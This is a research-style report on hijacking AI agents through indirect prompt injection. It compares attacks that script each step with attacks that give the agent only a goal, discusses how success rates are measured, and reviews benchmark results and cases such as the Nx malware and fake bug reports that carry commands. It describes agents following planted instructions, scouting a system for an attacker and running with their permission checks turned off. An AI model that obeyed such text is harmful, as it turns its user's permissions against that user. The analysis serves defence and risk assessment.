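# Hijacked AI agents that plan the attack themselves: judging the risk and deciding what to expose

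## What a hijacked agent is and how hijacking is measured

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing and calling tools until it finishes a task. Agents sort mail, browse the web, edit code and book travel, all of which require reading text that strangers wrote. A stranger who never deals with an agent directly can therefore put instructions into a web page, an email or a code comment and wait for an agent to read them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A hijack begins when the agent acts on the injected instructions instead of its user's.

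### The agent loop

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this loop works in OpenAI's coding agent. The user's request goes into a prompt, along with standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the program around the model runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model can make hundreds of tool calls before it writes an answer for the user.

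The model only produces text. Willison's *How coding agents work* gives the example of a user asking about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes a request for a weather function, and the surrounding software runs the function and adds the temperature to the prompt. If the tool reads email instead, the software adds whatever the sender wrote.

The model may treat that line as an instruction even when the prompt labels its parts. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, every item in the initial prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant) that indicates how much weight the item should have, but nothing forces the model to respect that role. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with a database. A programmer can pass a database a command and a value separately, and the engine will then never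 run the value as a command. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, with no separate channel for commands.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, trace the gap to the model's first layer, which turns each token into a vector of numbers. A given token gets the same vector whether it appears in the user's command or in a stranger's email, so the model has to infer from context which one it is reading. They rotated the vectors of everything that counts as data, so that data and instructions differ from the start. On one set of injection tests, this cut the average attack success rate on small open models from 45.6% to 28.1%. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge who is speaking by how a text sounds, whatever its label. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack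 Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), delimiters and written warnings help but create no hard security boundary.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was asked to translate a text but followed an instruction inside it instead. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this prompt injection, after SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Willison hoped for a fix like the one databases have, with separate inputs for instructions and data. By April 2023 he had added a note to the post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

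In Goodside's examples, the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks in which the user is the victim, because the instructions are hidden in content that the application fetches by itself. The researchers tested these attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on mock applications with access to mail, an address book and a memory. In one mock application, a single incoming email caused the assistant to send the injected text to the user's contacts.

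The underlying problem is older than language models, and computer security calls it the "confused deputy" problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates code) on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept a file of usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost. Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own permissions and its user's, and had no way to keep them apart.

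A confused deputy is a program that has some authority and is tricked into using it by someone who lacks that authority. The mail assistant fits this description because it holds its user's permissions and takes in text from anyone with the address. Hardy's compiler could be fixed, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit the likelihood and impact of an attack because they can't count on preventing it.

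### One message, written two ways

An assistant might be able to list and open messages, search the user's files and send mail. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant opens the messages, and the text of each is added to the prompt. One message, from an outsider, contains an instruction to forward a particular file to an outside address. If the model treats that instruction as part of its job, it will request a search for the file and then request that the mail tool send it. The surrounding program runs both requests because the user gave the assistant permission to search and to send.

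Whoever wrote that message planned most of the attack beforehand. They had to know or guess that the file existed, what it was called, and that the assistant could find and send it. This is a scripted injection, meaning that it names the actions to take. If the guess about the file is wrong, the attack probably fails.

Now suppose the message states only a goal, such as finding out what the company plans to bid for a certain contract. This is a goal-only injection. It names no file or tool, so the agent has to work out where the figure would be, what to search for, which draft is current, which of its tools can send information outside the company, and what to try when a search returns nothing. Most of this is ordinary office work that the user bought the agent to do, so a model that does it well for the user can presumably do it well for an attacker too.

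Greshake and colleagues already suspected this in 2023. In one of their Bing Chat sessions, the injected text told the chatbot to get the user's real name but suggested no topics or techniques. The chatbot moved from tomorrow's weather to the user's plans, then to their work as a journalist, and then asked whether they wrote under a pen name. This was a demonstration on a system that is now very old, and it had no success rate. Attacks have since grown longer, and *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides them into seven stages, starting with the injection.

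It isn't obvious whether a more capable agent is more dangerous when someone tries to hijack it. It may complete more of what the attacker wants, but it may also recognise more often that an instruction in a stranger's email didn't come from its user, in which case the hijack fails. To tell which effect is larger, testers have to measure the two separately, which much of the published testing doesn't do.

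### How a hijacking test works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test environment that many later papers use. Each test case pairs a user task with an injection task. The user task is an honest request, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments. The injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending a security code to an outside address. The agent works on the user task in a simulated setting with working tools and made-up data. The testers place the injection in data the agent has to read.

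There are four settings, and the testers cross every user task with every injection task in the same setting:

| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

That makes 629 cases. After each run, a short piece of ordinary code checks the simulated world to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved, for instance whether the money has left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a second language model as the judge, because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

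The injection tasks take from one to twenty steps. Some are scripted, and others give the agent only a goal. One banking task, for example, is to move as much money as possible to the attacker, so the agent has to find out how much it can move. Each task also comes with a reference list of tool calls that would accomplish it, which a tester can use to write a scripted attack.

In 2024 these attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in under 25% of cases. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) reports much lower first-attempt success rates, between 0.0% and 2.2%, for fixed-target attacks on AgentDojo across seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. A different family of attacks in the same paper reached 16.4% against one model, so a near-zero score is weak evidence that an agent resists attacks outside the test.

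### What "attack success rate" can mean

Nearly every paper in this field reports an attack success rate, but the term covers different measurements. Debenedetti and colleagues count an attack as successful when it achieves the attacker's goal, and so does *Heads of Security* (2026). *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), which studies web agents, likewise counts an attack aimed at a purchase only if the checkout goes through. It reports a separate rate for runs in which the injection disrupted the user's task without achieving the attacker's goal.

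Other figures measure success at a much earlier stage of the attack. WASP, a benchmark for browsing agents, has two success rates. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) explains that the "intermediate" rate measures how often the agent gets diverted at any point, while the "end-to-end" rate measures how often it completes the injection task. *AgentWatcher* (2026) uses only the intermediate rate for WASP, and measures it at the single step where the model first encounters the injection.

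The gap between intermediate and end-to-end rates can be very wide. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) found that ordinary web agents went astray in up to 52.8% of runs (the intermediate rate) and completed the attacker's task in up to 5.6% (the end-to-end rate). The two maxima may belong to different agents, but the agent that went astray in 52.8% of runs completed the attacker's task in at most 5.6%, which is at most about one diversion in nine. Readers need both rates to judge how often an agent leaves its task and how often the attack then succeeds.

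Three rates keep this straight:

- The **hijack rate** is the share of encounters with an injection in which the agent begins to follow it.
- The **completion rate** is the share of hijacks in which the agent fully achieves the attacker's aim.
- The **end-to-end success rate** is the share of all encounters in which the agent fully achieves the attacker's aim.

The last is the product of the other two:

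end-to-end success rate = hijack rate × completion rate

Two hypothetical agents could have the same end-to-end rate of 4% but carry different risks. One follows 40% of injections and completes 10% of those, while the other follows 5% and completes 80%. The person responsible for the first agent should worry that a better model could complete many more of the injections it follows. The second agent is protected almost entirely by its low hijack rate, and an attacker who finds a more persuasive wording removes that protection.

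AgentDojo measures success end to end, so a low score can mean that the agent ignored the injection or that it followed the injection but failed to complete the task. Debenedetti and colleagues suggested the second explanation for weaker models' low scores after finding that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. The measure also leaves out partial results, so one travel task that required booking the most expensive hotel in Paris and emailing out the user's personal details had a success rate of 0%, although the agent often did one of the two. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) objects to single success rates on similar grounds and sorts outcomes into four groups: the model refuses, it delivers part of the malicious content, the software around it intercepts the action, or the attack succeeds.

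The meaning of "hijacked" also varies. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), applies the word only when the agent completes the injection task. That definition excludes hijacks that fail halfway, which a better model might complete.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports both the ordinary success rate and the share of cases in which at least one of several attempts works. When CAISI repeated five injection tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had had an independent 57% chance on each try, 25 tries would have raised the rate to almost 100%, so some of the attacks must have kept failing.

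### Competence and capability

AI researchers usually call a model "capable" when it is good at things, but "capability" has an older, narrower meaning in computer security. Hardy uses it for something a program holds that both identifies a file and authorises the program to write to it. His solution for the compiler was to give it a capability for the statistics file, let each user supply one for the debugging output, and remove its general permission to write in the directory.

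This report distinguishes competence from capability. Competence is how well the model plans and carries out long tasks, whatever its permissions. A capability is a tool, permission, credential or data source that the deployment gives the agent. The mail assistant's skill at working out which draft holds the current bid is competence. Its access to the file store and its right to send mail are capabilities, and the company that set it up can quickly withdraw either one.

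The agent's tools and the model's competence interact. Without the mail tool, the assistant can't mail the file to anyone, however good the model is. But Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a tool for fetching web pages can also send information out. A more competent model is more likely to find that use without the attacker's help. A company that switches to a newer model may therefore increase what a hijacked agent can do, even if the tools and permissions stay the same.

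## Working out what the attacker must supply and what the agent supplies

Anyone judging a deployment can start by listing what an attack would need and who would provide each item. In the mail assistant example, suppose an outsider wants to know the company's bid for a contract. The outsider has to get text to the assistant and word it so that the model follows it. The outsider or the assistant also has to know which tools the assistant has and where the bid is, make a plan, deal with steps that fail, and get the bid out of the company. How much of this the outsider has to do depends on the kind of injection.

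| What the attack needs | Scripted injection | Goal-only injection |
|---|---|---|
| A place to put the text | Attacker | Attacker |
| Wording that the model follows | Attacker | Attacker |
| Knowledge of the tools | Attacker, beforehand | Agent, from the tool list in its prompt |
| Knowledge of the data | Attacker, beforehand | Agent, by searching |
| A plan | Attacker | Agent |
| Recovery from errors | Attacker, by writing in alternatives | Agent, as errors occur |
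| Permission to act | Deployment | Deployment |
| A way to get results out | Attacker names the tool and the destination | Agent picks the tool, attacker names the destination |

The division between what the attacker supplies and what the agent supplies is slightly blurred, because a competent model can correct mistakes in the attacker's script. If the attacker names a file that doesn't exist, the model may search for one with a similar name, as it would for its user.

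In both cases, the attacker must supply the access and the wording. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested computer-use agents, which operate a desktop and a browser. The attacker could write only where an ordinary visitor could, in a forum comment, a chat message or a shared file. Such an attacker can't see the user's request, so they have to guess what request brought the agent to that page and write the injected text to suit it. *RedTeamCUA* tested only cases where the guess was right. The agent's planning can't make up for a wrong guess, because the agent starts planning for the attacker only after the model has accepted the text as an instruction.

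An attacker can easily learn roughly what an agent's tools do. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) assumes an attacker who has learned this from public material, such as a product's advertised features, but who doesn't know a tool's name or the arguments it takes. That attacker talks to the agent directly, but someone writing a malicious email can read the same material. The email writer would need the name and arguments to spell out a tool call, but not to write an injection that states only a goal, because the agent already has them.

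An attacker who wants to steal information usually can't leave the last item entirely to the agent. The agent can choose between mail, chat and a web request, but the attacker has to say where the information should go. An attacker who only wants to cause damage doesn't need to supply a destination.

### A scale from exact commands to an open aim

Scripted and goal-only injections are the two ends of a scale. The examples below all concern a team lunch.

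| Level | Harmless example | What the agent has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Exact call | Call the calendar's "create event" function with the title "Team lunch", the date 12 March and the time 12:30. | Nothing |
| Named action | Put a team lunch in the calendar for 12:30 on 12 March. | Which tool to call, and how |
| Task with gaps | Put a team lunch in the calendar on the first day when everyone is free. | Who is on the team and when they are free |
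| Outcome | See to it that the team eats together this month. | Whether to book, write to people or reserve a table, and what to do if someone declines |
| Open aim | Do something that would make the team happier. | What to do at all |

Injections that specify exact calls or named actions are scripted. Those that give a task with gaps, an outcome or an open aim are goal-only, and each level leaves more to the agent than the one before. In AgentDojo, sending a given link to a named colleague is a named action, and moving as much money as possible is a task with gaps. Finding out the company's bid is an outcome. With an open aim, the attacker needn't know whether the company has a calendar, a bank account or a customer database, and can't predict what the agent will do.

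### The Advanced PromptWare Threat

*A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Substantial Harm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) gives an early statement of the goal-only model, at the open end of this scale. It uses "PromptWare" for input that makes a model attack the application it serves, and describes two versions that differ in what the attacker knows.

The simpler version is scripted and targets an email assistant that drafts a reply, checks whether it is safe to send, and rewrites it until it passes. To plan the attack, the attacker has to know about this cycle, either from reverse-engineering the application or from getting it to leak its prompts. The attacker then sends an email that makes every rewrite fail the check, so the assistant loops endlessly and runs up charges for model calls.

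The Advanced PromptWare Threat is meant for applications whose workings the attacker doesn't know. It has six steps:

1. Get the model to drop its safety restrictions, which is known as jailbreaking.
2. Work out what kind of application the model is running in.
3. Identify what is valuable there, such as databases or personal information.
4. List the kinds of damage that are possible.
5. Choose one.
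6. Carry it out.

The attacker writes the jailbreak and the instruction to go through the steps. The model fills in the rest while the application is running.

Cohen and colleagues demonstrated this on a shopping chatbot that turned customers' requests into database commands and ran them. The database had a table of products and prices, and a table of accounts with names, balances, addresses and phone numbers. The attacker, posing as a customer, sent one message containing a jailbreak and a short series of general questions, none of them about shopping. In its answers, the model described a shopping assistant, listed several actions that would benefit the customer at the shop's expense, and chose to change prices. It then wrote a database command that cut the price of every product by 10%, and the application passed the command to the database.

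This demonstration is weak evidence about today's agents. The researchers built the application themselves, don't name the model and give no success rate. The model dates from 2024 and is now very old. The attacker also typed to the chatbot directly, as a customer, and a shopping chatbot is supposed to obey customers. The demonstration therefore doesn't show whether the model would have obeyed text in a web page.

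The model also had less to discover than the six steps suggest, because its prompt already contained the names and columns of both tables. Its list of the sensitive information it could reach included medical records and credit card numbers, which the database didn't contain, so part of its reconnaissance was guesswork. The attacker had also fixed the order of the questions, which amounts to supplying the outline of a plan.

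Cohen and colleagues anticipate the objection that a real shop's database would reject such a command from a chatbot. They reply that they wanted to show a model finding a harmful action in an application the attacker didn't know, and that database permissions are a separate matter. That is a fair defence of their claim, but whether any of the shop's prices change still depends on those permissions.

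Agents now supply some of what the attacker had to supply in 2024. The applications Cohen and colleagues considered called the model several times but didn't necessarily pass its earlier findings to later calls. The injected text therefore also had to serve as a memory, by getting the model to copy that text and its own findings into each output. An agent loop like the one in Codex keeps every tool result in the prompt, so the attacker doesn't have to supply a memory. The outline of questions is probably unnecessary too, since people use agents so that they don't have to write one.

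### Reconnaissance after the break-in

Nassi is also one of the four authors of the promptware kill chain. "Kill chain" is a security term for the sequence of stages an attack passes through, and Brodt and colleagues list seven for attacks that begin with a prompt:

1. **Initial access:** the injected text gets into the model's prompt.
2. **Privilege escalation:** a jailbreak overcomes the model's training to refuse.
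3. **Reconnaissance:** the model finds out what the application contains and can do.
4. **Persistence:** the instructions survive into later sessions.
5. **Command and control:** the attacker sends new instructions to the hijacked application.
6. **Lateral movement:** the attack spreads to other agents, users or systems.
7. **Actions on objective:** the model does what the attacker wanted, such as stealing data.

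In a conventional intrusion, attackers study the target from outside before choosing a way in. In Brodt and colleagues' account, this reconnaissance happens after entry, and the hijacked model does it. Their example is text that an attacker places on a compromised website without knowing which application will read it. Once the text is in the prompt, the model can identify the files, tools and databases within reach and work out which harmful actions they allow.

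This is convenient for attackers, and it can also make the attack harder for defenders to detect. Someone who probes a company's network from outside may leave traces before doing any harm. A hijacked agent, however, explores using its own permissions, and opening folders and reading documentation are part of its normal work for its user.

Whether attackers actually work this way is a different question. Brodt and colleagues examined 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They say that at least 21 of them passed through four or more stages, and their table of incidents gives 22:

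| Period | Entries | Four or more stages |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 |

No entry has more than five stages. Attacks have clearly grown longer, but a long attack can still be scripted from start to finish. Only one of the 36 entries, the shopping chatbot, shows reconnaissance. Brodt and colleagues call reconnaissance optional and write that in many attacks the later steps were "statically pre-determined" for a particular application. So although their record is good evidence that injections can set off long attacks, it is only weak evidence that agents plan them.

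The count may understate how often the model did some of the planning. Many of the entries are demonstrations by researchers, who had time to study a product themselves and didn't need the model to do it. The reconnaissance column also covers only attempts to probe the application. The table marks no reconnaissance for Greshake and colleagues' 2023 work, although in one of their sessions Bing Chat worked out for itself how to coax the user into revealing their name. The table omits the Nx attack of August 2025, in which malicious code used developers' own coding assistants to look for files worth stealing.

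Other catalogues are less help here. *SoK* (2026) classifies injection techniques but leaves reconnaissance out of its scheme, treating it as part of an attack's life cycle. A tester who works through such a catalogue will try many wordings but won't necessarily vary how much the attacker knows.

### What ignorance costs an attacker

Debenedetti and colleagues did vary it, but only for two facts, the model's name and the user's name. Their standard AgentDojo injection addresses the model by name and claims to come from the user, who is also named. They ran this injection against GPT-4o with correct names, with wrong names, and with "the model" and "the user" instead of names.

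| Names in the injection | End-to-end success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.8% |
| Correct user | 46.1% |
| Correct model | 44.8% |
| Correct user and model | 47.7% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% |

An attacker who doesn't know the names and leaves them out succeeds 1.9 percentage points less often than one who knows both, a difference too small to be sure of on a test of 629 cases. The choice of test version can matter more. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that much the same attack on GPT-4o succeeded 57.7% of the time on a later version of AgentDojo with 949 cases.

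A wrong guess is far more expensive, because it cuts the success rate roughly in half. If *p* is the chance that the attacker has the user's name right, using the name pays only when

*p* × 46.1 + (1 − *p*) × 23.2 > 45.8

which requires *p* to be above about 0.987. An attacker who is 95% sure of the name should still leave it out.

Scripted injections contain other guesses besides names, such as which file to open, what the tool is called and which arguments it takes. An attacker who writes down only the aim doesn't have to guess these details. The experiment with names doesn't measure how much such guesses lower an attack's chance of success, but the combined effect could be large. Suppose a script depends on four such details, the attacker has an independent 80% chance of getting each one right, and any mistake ruins the attack. The whole script would then be right in 0.8⁴, or about 41%,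 of cases.

So an attacker who hijacks a planning agent doesn't need to know things that the agent can look up. Planning doesn't help if the attacker guesses the user's request wrong or uses wording that the model ignores, because either mistake defeats the attack before any planning starts. The attacker can also avoid the penalty for wrong names without a planner, by leaving the names out.

Not knowing the tools may hinder an attacker less than the four-guess example suggests. *ToolTweak* (2025) studies attackers who offer a tool of their own and reword its name and description so that agents choose it over its competitors. Agents running on a DeepSeek model chose the attacker's tool about 73% of the time when the attacker could see one tool, and 81.6% when the attacker could see them all. The experiment doesn't involve hijacking an agent, so the figures don't carry over directly, but the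 attack worked fairly well with only partial knowledge of the target.

Most tests assume that the attacker already knows the target system. Liao and colleagues' injections give the exact location of the file to steal or delete, and the organisers of a large public attack competition in 2026 also assumed a well-informed attacker. A company therefore can't use these results to estimate how much protection it gets from outsiders' ignorance of its systems, or how much of that protection it loses when the agent finds the missing information itself.

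### Why an open aim may invite refusal

Leaving the plan to the agent also has a drawback for the attacker, because a goal-only injection has to state an aim. The model then has to reason about that aim, perhaps by working out which documents are confidential and which tools reach outside the company, and at each point it may recognise that something is wrong and stop. With a script, the attacker can instead divide a theft into steps that look like office work, such as opening a document and mailing it to an address, without mentioning what they are for.

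The effect builds up over a long task. If the model has a 5% chance of stopping at each of ten decisions, the attack gets through all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), compared with 41% for the script with four guesses. If the chance of stopping is 10%, the figure falls to about 35% and the script is the better choice. All these numbers are invented, but they show that the better choice depends on how likely the model is to stop at each decision.

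Brodt and colleagues note that an injection may need no jailbreak if it asks for something the model would do anyway. In the shopping chatbot attack, Cohen and colleagues asked for an action that might damage the system, so they began with a jailbreak. A jailbreak gives the model more to refuse and any filter in front of it more to catch.

There is some evidence that models balk at visible harm. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing out an authentication code. *On Task, Off Track* has figures for newer models. It includes "near-target" attacks, which push the agent towards a result close to what the user asked for. Some of these targets are merely incorrect and others are harmful. These are first-attempt success rates on AgentDojo:

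| Model | Incorrect target | Harmful target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 13.1% | 5.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 9.6% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 6.2% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4% | 1.4% |

Attacks with harmful targets succeeded less often against all seven models, by a factor of about 1.8 to 6.5. Refusal is the obvious explanation, but the harmful targets may also have been harder to carry out.

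*PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) gives less direct support. In this system, one copy of a model writes a plan, another carries it out, and a third, the critic, judges whether the plan still serves the user's goal. Wang used GPT-5 in all three roles and tested injections that replaced the goal and injections that planted false facts. Both changed the plans by similar amounts (0.57 and 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the critic flagged 90% of the plans with a replaced goal, compared with 40% of those built on false facts.

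Wang counts a flagged plan as a successful attack and concludes that GPT-5 is highly vulnerable. That is reasonable for judging whether the planner went astray, but an attacker who needs the plan to go unnoticed fails in the 90% of cases where it is flagged. A new goal seems easier to spot than a false premise, at least for a checker that compares the plan with the user's request, though many deployments have no such checker.

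An attacker can avoid some refusals by choosing an aim that doesn't sound harmful, such as getting an answer to "What do we plan to bid?", which a colleague might well ask. Similarly, in the results for incorrect targets, models that resisted visible harm were more willing to produce a wrong result that resembled the user's task. Refusal is therefore likely to protect better against sabotage than against requests for ordinary but confidential information.

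Refusal also doesn't depend only on the attacker's goal. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) took 27 injection tasks from AgentDojo and delivered them while the agent was still planning. With the paper's defence switched off, the injections succeeded in 50.7% of 905 runs on GPT-5.5 and 43.7% of 796 runs on Claude Haiku. The fixed-target attacks in *On Task, Off Track* succeeded at most 2.2% of the time on the same benchmark. The models and attacks differ, so the two results don't isolate the effect of timing, but they do show that AgentDojo's goals aren't plainly harmful enough for recent models to refuse them reliably.

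### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have tried scripted and goal-only versions of the same attack on the same current model. *RedTeamCUA*, by Liao and colleagues, comes closest. It tests 24 harmful aims, each written both as an exact command and in plain language. These are combined with nine ordinary user requests, each in a vague and a detailed version, to make 864 cases. The difference between the exact commands and the plain-language versions varied across the forum, the chat program and the file-sharing site.

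Even if one form had clearly done better, that wouldn't have settled the question, because both forms name the action to take and give the location of any file to be stolen or deleted. On the scale above, the comparison is between an exact call and a named action, and the agent never has to find anything out for itself.

AgentDojo has most of what a proper comparison would need. A tester could write one injection from a task's reference list of tool calls and another from the attacker's goal alone, try each in the same email, and record the hijack rate and the completion rate separately. Repeating the test with one wrong detail in the list of tool calls would show how much a bad guess hurts the attack.

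Until someone runs that test, a company can't say whether an attacker who knows its systems and scripts each step is a greater threat than an outsider who gives the agent only a goal. It can still fill in the list of what each attacker needs. For the outsider, it should assume that the attacker effectively knows whatever the agent can look up, because keeping file names and internal tools secret stops only attackers who have to write the plan themselves.

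## Checking the threat against attacks that have happened

Attackers have made other people's coding agents search for secrets, and they have planted text meant to hijack agents. It is much harder to find a case that combines the two, where the attacker plants only a goal and the hijacked agent works out how to reach it. Of the published cases, many are demonstrations by researchers, some are real attempts that failed or were stopped, and a few are attacks that caused losses.

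### The Nx attack

One well-documented loss began on 26 August 2025 with Nx, a tool for building software. Developers download it about four million times a week from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025) traces the break-in to an automated check on Nx's code repository. The check pasted the title of each proposed change into a command, so a stranger could write a title that ran as code. The attackers used this flaw to get the token that serves as a password for releasing new versions. This step did not involve a language model, but the check still treated a stranger's text as a command.

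Over about two hours, the attackers published 19 malicious versions of eight packages. Each contained a script that ran as soon as someone installed the package. On Mac and Linux machines, the script copied the developer's environment variables, which often contain passwords, and collected access tokens for npm and the code-hosting site GitHub. It then uploaded the stolen data to a public repository it created in the victim's own GitHub account. It also edited the terminal's start-up files so that every new terminal window tried to shut the machine down, which probably made the attack easier to notice.

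A user reported the poisoned versions of Nx within two hours, and npm removed them about two hours later. Kurmi found thousands of public repositories holding stolen credentials. On 28 August, attackers began using such credentials to make companies' private code public.

The script also checked whether the developer had a command-line agent from Anthropic, Google or Amazon. If so, it started the agent with its permission checks turned off and gave it a written prompt to list files that might contain secrets or cryptocurrency wallets. Kurmi calls this the first known case of malware using developers' AI tools for reconnaissance.

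Ordinary malware launched the agents and put its request where a user's own request would go. This differs from indirect prompt injection, where an agent comes across the request in something like a web page or a code comment while working for someone else. Even an agent that could perfectly tell its user's words from a stranger's would have taken the request for the user's. The attackers already had code running with the developer's permissions, so the agents added some competence but no access.

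The attackers also left little of the planning to the AI agent. The first version of their request specified where to look, what kinds of file name to look for and where to put the list, which is close to a named action on the scale from exact commands to open aims. Ordinary code did most of the stealing. For instance, it got the GitHub token, which Kurmi describes as an apparent prime target, by running GitHub's own command-line program. Most of the known damage would probably have happened even if the machines had no AI installed.

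### How well the borrowed agents worked

In *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, McCarty (2025), head of research at the security company Safety, examined 11 of the 19 poisoned versions and found that the attackers had rewritten the request three times during those two hours. McCarty ran all four versions of the request on a Mac, using Claude and Gemini with their permission checks off, as the malware did.

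| Version | Framing of the request | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A search for wallets and keys | Complied every time and listed 37,810 files | Refused every time |
| Second | An authorised security test, covering text files in general | Found nothing in one run and about 408,000 files in another | Complied and listed 181,071 files |
| Third | A routine file search | Failed every time | Worked in 2 of 10 runs |
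| Fourth | A routine search for configuration files | Created the list in 2 of 5 repeat runs, then reported that it couldn't | Listed 89 files |

The last cell is uncertain because McCarty reports that Claude found 89 files every time in the tests, but its success rate in the summary is 50%.

Only Claude's response to the first version was a plain refusal. Many of the other failures happened because the agent searched only the folder it started in, which was empty in these tests. The empty folder probably makes the attack look weaker than it was. As McCarty points out, many victims were running Nx through a code editor, where the agent would have started in a project folder and might have found credentials.

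The successful attacks also achieved less than they appear to have. A list of 181,071 text files is closer to an inventory of the disk than to a list of secrets, and somebody would still have had to sort it. Claude refused the first request, which made it clear that the attackers were after wallets and keys. The second request hid this well enough for Claude to comply, but an agent that doesn't know the purpose of a search can't use it to choose the right files. Goal-only injections involve the same trade-off between telling the agent enough to choose well and hiding enough to avoid a refusal.

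The agents did recover from some errors. In one run of the first version, Gemini's search command failed because it wasn't compatible with macOS, so Gemini rewrote the command and carried on. A conventional script would have needed the alternative command written in advance.

McCarty concludes that the AI part often didn't work and that the attackers seem to have been testing it on their victims. The success rates are for models from 2025 and are weak evidence about current ones.

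### Who did the planning in the 2026 cases

Three widely reported cases from 2026 do involve planted text that an agent reads. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a demonstration for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems. The researchers built a repository with no malicious code in it. A developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to get the project running. Claude Code read the setup notes, installed what they listed, tried to start the program and got an error message that named a setup command. It ran the command, which fetched further instructions from outside the repository and gave the researchers control of the machine.

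The researchers planned all of this. Claude Code only read an error message and tried the suggested fix, as a human developer in a hurry might well have done. The user had asked it to set up the project, and it never visibly left that task, so a defence that looks for departures from the user's goal would have had no departure to detect. Hall and Engelbrecht give no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often.

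Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack the company calls "agentjacking". The attack uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Many websites publish the key that lets their pages send reports to Sentry, so a stranger can send a fake one. Tenet's fake report included a command to run, presented as Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with outstanding errors, the agent read the report and ran the command with the developer's permissions.

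The text included the command, so this was a scripted injection, and the agent had almost nothing to work out. Muncaster (2026) reports in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that the attack succeeded 85% of the time across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Muncaster doesn't say whether that is 85% of attempts, agents or organisations. Agents also ran the command when told to ignore untrusted data, but Muncaster gives no separate rate for those cases. An attack that needs only one command is unlikely to fail halfway, so the 85% mostly reflects how readily agents were hijacked. It is weak evidence of how well they would carry out a long task for an attacker.

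Tenet's case is a demonstration, though part of it took place outside a laboratory. The company reports that more than 100 agents acted on its injected errors in "controlled testing", and that it confirmed execution at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers.

The third case seems to involve a real attacker. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported that the company had stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing a package known to be malicious. The agent was following an instruction file in the Downloads folder. Coding agents look for such files in the folder where they start and treat them as guidance from the project's owner. A web page can save a file to Downloads without a click, so Forever suggests that a website could have planted the instructions there. The company showed that this works, but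 nobody knows how the file reached the customer.

*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes the file as looking like ordinary engineering notes, with the attack in a section near the end. That section had instructions for the agent to change its own settings so that the malicious package would install, and to start a second session with its usual restrictions off. Here too, the attacker had written the steps. When Forever ran the unchanged file on Codex in an isolated machine, the attack worked in more than 90% of attempts, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malware. In a separate test with Forever's own file, Claude Code leaked a login token about half the time.

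This was an attempt, since no malicious code ran on the customer's machine. It is unclear how much harm the package would have done. David notes that the criminal campaign behind it delivers malware to Windows systems, but the planted file relied on a macOS program.

| Case | Kind of event | Who wrote the steps | What the agent added |
|---|---|---|---|
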